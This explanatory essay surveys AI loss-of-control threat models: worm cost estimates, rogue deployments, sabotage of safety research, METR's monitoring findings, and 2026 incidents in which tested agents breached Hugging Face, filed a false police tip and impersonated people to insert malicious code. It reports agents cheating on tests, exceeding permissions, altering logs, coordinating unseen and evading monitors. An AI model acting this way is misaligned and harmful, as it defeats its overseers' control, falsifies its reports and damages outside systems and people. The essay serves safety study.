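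Dubber and Lazar use the old worms to answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile. If programs that could not adapt did so much harm, they argue, an agent that could adapt should find it even easier to operate on the internet. But little could go wrong with the old worms, whereas an agent can misread a situation or get stuck. Adaptability might even make a weapon easier to confine. NotPetya could not recognise that it had reached a Danish shipping company, while an agent might recognise this and stop. The owner would then be relying on every copy's judgement, with no chance to correct it.

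### Three remedies

Dubber and Lazar's first proposal is to keep these weapons from spreading. Governments should not leak them or give them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models with strong cyber abilities. The 2017 worms support this proposal, since both used US National Security Agency tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. But the proposal would not stop a state from building and releasing its own agent.

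The second is research on defence, such as software that detects unusual behaviour, decoys that lure an agent into a closed environment, and ways to disable an agent already inside a network. This work is still mostly at the research stage, and an agent that adapts to defences is hard to counter.

The third is to make infrastructure more resilient by dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls, and storing backups offline. This option has the best evidence. NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data, and one crucial server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline. Offline backups work no matter who built the weapon, even if some of it is never found.

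Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect. It is therefore odd that they propose no remedies that involve the weapon's design. A state that ignored a ban might still be willing to build an expiry date into its weapons, because they could hurt its own companies, as NotPetya hurt Russian ones.

### A worm model with numbers

Halstead and Righetti offer a rare example of a quantified threat model. It covers misuse, in which people release a worm on purpose and AI only helps them make it. They ask how much the expected damage would rise if AI could help many more people develop "elite exploits". An elite exploit is code that uses software flaws to take far-reaching control of a computer remotely, without its user doing anything, and that works on more than 10 million systems.

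The causal chain has four links. AI helps someone to develop an elite exploit. That person manages to build the rest of the worm, is willing to release it, and causes damage when it destroys data on a large number of machines. For each class of attacker *i*, the chance of an attack in a given year is

p_i = capability_i × willingness_i

The classes then combine:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_5)

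expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage

The table shows Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest | At least one is willing | Attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | Under 0.01% |
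| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a chance of about 4% a year. Halstead and Righetti think a major worm today would cost between $10 billion and roughly $150 billion, with the upper figure based on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's. The expected damage is therefore between $0.4 billion and $6 billion a year, depending on which cost is used.

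They then suppose that AI lets a quarter of professionals working alone develop an elite exploit within three months. In their default scenario, anyone can download the AI and it has no safeguards. In their simulations, this adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, with 90% intervals spanning one to two orders of magnitude.

Halstead and Righetti's table suggests that the exploit isn't the only bottleneck, though they regard it as the main one. Raising the lone professional's figure for the exploit from 0.1% to 25%, and changing nothing else, lifts the annual chance of an attack only from about 4% to 6%. If AI also raised the figure for building the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the annual chance would be about 14%. The 2017 leak also suggests that other bottlenecks matter, because it made elite exploits available to everyone, yet the two major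 worms that followed came from states. Halstead and Righetti reply that patches closed the opportunity within about three months, so lone hackers may have run out of time.

The estimated chance of an attack today depends most on the willingness of organised groups and states. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put willingness at 57% for states like North Korea and 35% for the most powerful states. Using the experts' willingness estimates raises the annual chance of an attack from 4% to about 46%. Using the superforecasters' estimates gives 12%, close to the historical rate of two such attacks between 2009 and 2025. Only four experts answered this part of the survey, so their figure deserves little weight, but the disagreement, like Dubber and Lazar's second step, is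 about what states would be prepared to do.

The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had reached the assumed level, about 3.5 times the estimate without AI at that level. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. Most expected AI to reach that level around 2030, which now looks too late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while its Mythos model did so 181 times a few months later.

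Parts of this model also apply to loss of control. The number of machines a worm can reach depends on software and defences, and a wiped computer costs as much to replace whether or not anyone controlled the worm. The willingness column does not apply, because it describes the motives of human attackers. For a military agent, that column would have to show the chance that a state releases the agent or lets it escape, multiplied by the chance that recall fails. Neither paper includes an estimate of the chance that recall fails.

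The estimated cost of recovery only partly applies to an agent that can return after cleanup. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that rewrite themselves after release, and the Lloyd's scenarios assume a one-time cost of $350 to clean each infected device. If an agent kept regaining access, victims would pay repeatedly, and the total would depend on how long the agent survived, which the model does not include as an input.

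## What could AI agents do inside the companies that build them?

Many researchers expect the first serious loss of control to start inside an AI company, because the agents that do coding and research there have broad permissions, can use large amounts of computing power and help to build their successors. They expect this even though the company can reach these agents, which run on machines it controls. The owners of a runaway cyber weapon, by contrast, might have no way to reach it.

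The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a model is likely to get powerful access inside the company that builds it before it gets such access anywhere else. It also argues that goals such as self-preservation are most likely to become prominent there, that chips are easiest to obtain there, and that sabotage inside an AI company could do the most to change how AI develops.

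People at technology companies commonly let an agent use all of their permissions without asking before each step, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers charity. An agent working for a research scientist may therefore be able to do anything the scientist can on the company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI give model weights extra protection by requiring two people to approve access, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule.

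Outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces, which tells them little about permissions and monitoring inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, therefore recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

### Rogue deployments

Anthropic describes two forms of rogue deployment, in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. Without its weights leaving the company, a model could start a complete copy of itself on some of the company's chips, or start a program with special access to a copy that the company already runs.

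That removes most of the obstacles to an escape, because the agents use the company's chips and the company pays the bill.

A company that discovers a rogue deployment is in a better position than a government chasing an escaped AI. It controls the machines, so it doesn't face the legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues described. But its staff would have to tell the rogue agents apart from legitimate ones running the same model, or stop every agent and halt their own work.

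In February 2026, Anthropic considered escape less dangerous than most of the other routes it examined. It doubted that an escaped model could do much irreversible harm, and thought that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. A rogue deployment is dangerous only if it keeps working, but an escape can do harm even if the model then fails to support itself, because criminals might steal the copied weights.

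If it keeps working, it can lead to a wider loss of control. The agents could use their unsupervised time to weaken the company's security, tamper with its research, corrupt the training of the next model or prepare an escape. The company would then unknowingly be building more capable models on systems it no longer fully controlled.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. The definition of a rogue deployment depends only on what people know and have permitted, although the word does suggest rebellion. An agent that secretly started extra copies of itself to finish a task on time would qualify.

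### Sabotage of safety research

An agent can also do damage through the work that people give it. Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. It prioritises sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 4% to 6%. The model need not intend harm, since a mistake in a critical experiment could have the same effect.

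Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the deliberate version in a personal essay, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He thinks a more intelligent system would probably carry out any eventual takeover, but that things would probably go wrong earlier, when models of roughly human ability start doing most alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

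In his main scenario, a fictional company called MAGMA uses a model to run its machine-learning experiments. Staff approve each action but take no other precautions against sabotage. Training on long research tasks has given the model a misaligned goal, and it acts to preserve that goal in its successors. When MAGMA has the model test itself for misalignment, the model corrupts the results. Staff notice some of the errors and take them for the ordinary mistakes of a useful but imperfect assistant.

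The harm spreads because the company trusts the tests. Believing its models are safe, it releases a misaligned one or trains a successor with the same goal. If the successor does even more of the safety research, people are less likely to find the original fault. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which Agent-4 designs Agent-5.

Hubinger thinks the model would need to plan, understand its own situation, avoid suspicion and act consistently. Consistency may be the hardest, because MAGMA runs the same checks several times and has the model review its own work. Many copies must all stick to a plan that they may have no chance to discuss, since one copy that reported honestly could expose the others.

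Hubinger proposes a war game to test for these abilities. The model writes instructions for copies of itself, which then try to get a misaligned system past a simulated company's safety checks without further contact. Human teams would also play, so that the difficulty can be set to a level where most unprepared teams lose but some well-prepared ones win. A model that couldn't find a winning strategy probably couldn't carry out the MAGMA scenario either. Hubinger doesn't think anyone could realistically build the full test soon.

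Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against eight routes to catastrophe. Two concern its use by other AI developers and governments, and the other six are below. The last two columns show how much reassurance Anthropic took from the model's apparent lack of inclination to do harm, and from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Route | Harmful acts needed | Complexity | Lack of inclination | Monitoring |
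|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across much safety research | Many | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important safety projects | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security holes left for later models | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupted training data for later models | A moderate number | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Escape with the weights | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
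| Persistent rogue deployment | A moderate number | High | Moderate | Weak |

Rogue deployment has the weakest protection of the six. Monitoring offers little reassurance, the evidence about inclination is only moderate, and Anthropic listed no other substantial safeguard. The remaining protection is the difficulty of the task, since Anthropic thought a model with Claude Opus 4.6's abilities would struggle to keep up a complicated deception. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

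Deliberately poor work is a different problem because each act is simple and looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's main reassurance is that the model would have to do it very often, which would require a consistent motive that Anthropic's tests had not found. Because people also took part in every critical stage of research, Anthropic thought such sabotage was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. That limit is weak because if a safeguard took eight weeks instead of two while the rest of the company worked at full speed, the next model might be ready before the safeguard was. Anthropic expects human involvement to provide less protection as AI does more of the research.

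A few well-chosen acts of sabotage are easier to undo. Anthropic argues that it could reverse most of the harm if it found out reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the rest. This works only if staff recognise the errors they find as sabotage, and in Hubinger's scenario MAGMA finds some of the errors but learns nothing from them.

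### Apollo's map

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) gathers many such routes into an interactive diagram. It draws on Hubinger's work, Anthropic's reports and publications from the UK's AI Security Institute. The central worry is that a misaligned AI used in research passes its misalignment on to later systems.

The map applies to a highly capable AI system that its developer uses to automate at least part of AI research. The system must also be a schemer, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo does not assume that the system does everything perfectly or escapes detection.

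AI companies already meet the first condition by their own account, and they are working towards the second. The dispute is mostly about scheming. Apollo points out that a scheming model would hide its intentions, so a developer might use one without knowing. This is a good reason to be careful about tests that find no scheming, but we can't infer from it how likely scheming is.

Apollo also limits the map to routes in which the AI itself carries out the harmful steps. That excludes people who might deliberately help an AI, as well as passive loss of control, such as company staff approving research they no longer understand.

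### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most direct evidence on whether rogue deployments were possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

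METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. This report groups the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours reports that a METR researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and that the company's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. In a separate test of judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four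 days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond what they had permission to do, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. On one programming task that METR had made unusually difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates in general.

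One case shows how this could lead to a rogue deployment. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular older model to solve a problem, but its account for that model had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scoring covered only the results, searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power might take some from the company that built it for the same reason.

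METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. The evidence that agents have a motive for a small rogue deployment is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the scheming that Apollo's map assumes.

Some of the evidence on opportunity came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. He defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private, and METR concluded that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. The most capable models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a model would have trouble hiding its plans. Rein estimated that a misaligned Claude trying to do anything significant would be caught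 within days, or weeks at most. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found.

METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that they could not have made those deployments highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours omits METR's "plausibly" and states that models now have what they need to start such deployments. METR's summary does not describe an agent actually starting one.

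A small rogue deployment is much easier to start than to sustain because each further step is another chance to be caught. Suppose monitoring catches 5% of suspicious actions, independently of one another. An agent that needs three such actions has an 86% chance of going unnoticed (0.95³), but one that needs a hundred has a chance of about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) similarly found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable and covert effort, but less against harms from one-off actions. Sabotage that takes only a few steps may therefore remain a problem even where monitoring is good enough to stop a lasting rogue deployment.

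On Stix and colleagues' scale, a small rogue deployment that the company finds and switches off would count as a deviation at most. But in May 2026, METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months. That July, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to organise their attack on Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

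### The limits of the pilot

METR is open about how much the exercise depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so the public can't tell whether another company started the process and withdrew, perhaps because the results were embarrassing.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected such decisions.

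But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which made the pilot more independent than many company-specific reviews. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. METR stands by the pilot's conclusions but wants clearer rules on what companies must disclose in future assessments.

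METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In early December, its front page listed no second Frontier Risk Report, though METR may not have abandoned the plan. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise, from August to October. It also proposes a new format that would examine alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research separately.

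METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is narrower than the pilot and examines how much AI is speeding up research at a single company. This matters for sabotage because a model that does more of the research has more opportunities to corrupt it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders have little means of checking them.

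Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

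METR has also questioned how Anthropic judges the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from such research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

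Such judgements are becoming harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to lead METR's pilot, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

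## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

Over a weekend in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. By October, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported that agents under test had taken harmful actions on the live internet. These are the closest real events so far to the published scenarios.

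### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a specified flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives an attacker no way to reach the flag.

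In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber safeguards switched off.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found that more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

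The agents soon worked out the correct flags and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around the one they expected. They turned to Hugging Face partly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

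By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

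METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. The evidence fits both views. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 were classified as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30, but METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

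### Helping, refusing and hiding

Many agents did things that could only benefit the others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the information would "save hundreds". One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. But agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

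Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task and might be wrong. One called it malicious activity and refused to take part, and OpenAI found others that "walked away". But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack joined in.

When the agents had scruples about an action, they usually changed their methods more than their goal. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent dropped the plan, but the agent that vetoed it had itself made two of the discoveries that gave the agents a way into Hugging Face. In another case, an agent paused because the action it was considering was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

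No agent alerted a person, though METR's search found between three and six that considered it. One decided that reporting the problem wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents aimed to deceive a scorer they imagined, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That seems compatible with METR's finding only if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

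### Eight weeks of warnings

Agents had used at least one other message board before the one in July. They began leaving notes for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using a message board, but OpenAI reports that the people on call saw no need to stop the run.

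On 4 July the agents overloaded and crashed the service that hosted the board. Security staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level access to it. The staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day. The research model had gone through part of its training while the first board existed, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced this way of communicating, a habit that erasing the board did not remove.

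Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alarm about its own systems. By then, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had already improved it using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since the one on 27 June didn't stop the run.

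### What the investigators could not see

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. This restriction excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's research cluster. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

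OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators also acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

The amount of data may have been a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

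All this makes the account of the agents' motives less certain than the account of the break-in, which Hugging Face had discovered independently.

### A false murder tip and some invented programmers

Anthropic's cases involved fewer agents. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

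The models' belief in what they had read does not seem to fully explain their actions. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic stresses that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that the models kept to the exercise, and that none tried to hide what it had done.

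Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

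The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Other Claude models exploited flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data, and Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that agents had also meddled with government sites. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

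The British case involved deliberate deception of people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

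AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. The task was hard, and a mistake in the set-up sometimes made it look impossible by legitimate means. But in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

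### Against the scenarios

The table compares the three best-documented cases with the main elements of the takeover and escape scenarios.

| Element | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four test incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-out | Yes | No, a mistake left the models online | No, AISI had allowed internet access |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents | None | One agent left messages and accounts that later agents used |
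| Concealment | Mostly aimed at an automated scorer | None | Aimed at people |
| Long-term aims | None found | None found | None found |
| Lasting escape | No | No | No |
| Harm | A breach of one company, with limited private data exposed | Attacks on real organisations' systems | None identified |

OpenAI's agents coordinated more than many scenarios assume. In Hubinger's story about sabotage at an AI company, copies of a model must follow the same plan without being able to discuss it, but OpenAI's agents created their own opportunity for discussion. They also coordinated despite having different tasks, whereas the copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* all share one goal.

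The incidents also showed a modest form of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 sought shared infrastructure or login details for general use. These resources would be useful for many purposes, but the agents sought them only to pass a test. Agent-4 and Sable seek power for goals that would outlast any single task, and these incidents have shown nothing comparable.

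The agents' reasoning still ran on their developers' machines, so the developers could stop it. The attack lost momentum when many of OpenAI's agents stopped at once on 12 July. The harm was also small by the standards of the scenarios. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Even that sum is far below the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as the upper limit of a deviation.

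The attack fits Barak's idea that models' misbehaviour usually relates to their tasks fairly well, since it began as an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI also found that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. This supports Barak's view that one AI can monitor another.

The sacrifices fit less well. An agent that ruins its own result to help unrelated agents with different tasks has moved some way from its assigned task, and one agent wrote that the group had "diverged" from the original challenge. All 1,200 agents could see what the others were doing, and none reported it. Nobody had asked them to act as monitors, so this doesn't refute Barak, but it suggests that companies can't rely on an agent to report such behaviour unprompted.

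The closest match among the published stories is one of the least dramatic, Shah and colleagues' story of a coding AI whose goal was to get people to click "merge". OpenAI's agents were trying to get a pass mark and hacked into a company to do so. Unlike the coding AI, they showed no sign of pursuing any goal after the test was over, and they already had the answers they needed.

None of the scenarios described so far included agents using what earlier, unrelated agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. Eggsyntax's self-replicating assistants come closest, since they also survive as text, but they are copies of a single agent. People clearing up after such an incident would have to stop the agents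 and also find whatever they had left behind.

### The dispute over what they mean

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but some security experts were suspicious of how it said so. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, who found the kill switch in the WannaCry worm, described the company's first announcement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have powerful models.

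Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has no such interest and is more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she also called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately in search of answers, but found a large organisation working to undermine its own assessment. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

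In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents within an AI company set up a hidden rogue deployment and weaken the systems meant to find it. They recruit newer, more capable models while the company hands over more of its work to AI. In late August 2026, she thought the best agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027.

The July incident wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started all the agents and could stop them. Cotra's "halfway" also depends on which steps one counts. The agents' activity was ambitious and large in scale, but they did little to hide from people and made no effort to keep running after the test ended. In its spring assessment, METR had found models weak at this kind of stealth. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been worried about human investigators instead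 of a scorer. AISI's case offers some support for this, since Mythos 5 did try to deceive people, though not very well.

Many security specialists see a more ordinary failure. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects their views. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because the models need hardware found almost only in data centres.

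Amodei warned that an AI-run botnet could take over the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would work, persist or evade the police. A threat model needs all three explanations, and the replication experiments haven't provided them either.

These objections are strong against a lasting escape but weaker against Cotra's scenario, in which the agents never leave the data centre and the company pays for their chips. The complaint about basic precautions is only partly right. OpenAI did leave its monitoring off and let a suspicious run continue, but the agents also exploited several flaws that nobody had known about. A competent security team could have limited the damage, though it could not have patched those flaws in advance. Platformer's column *A big week for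 AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan look for a middle ground. They are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity did, and remain under human control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree with the security experts that the incidents are primarily a security problem and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think the security of AI agents is solved, and they expect agents to outgrow today's methods unless companies and governments invest in better ones.

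Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with many safety researchers about what to do next. They expect extra money to achieve more if it is spent on controlling agents than on giving them better aims. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against particular dangers one at a time. They consider cyberattacks an urgent danger because agents can carry them out without people.

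The incident gives some support to both halves of this. Controls worked when OpenAI tried them afterwards, and AISI's case ended when a sceptical maintainer refused the code. But the hundredfold drop came partly from instructions that made the model less inclined to attack, so controlling an agent is not clearly distinct from improving its behaviour. Training had also made the problem worse by rewarding some of the habits the agents later used.

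Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. The admission about companies is the most damaging to their position, because a strategy based on control works only if companies use the controls.

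They maintain that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because rogue behaviour became obvious and caused a public outcry while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Cotra attributes this clumsiness to luck, since the agents happened to be trying to fool a machine. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the next group of agents will be as easy to notice than about what happened in July.

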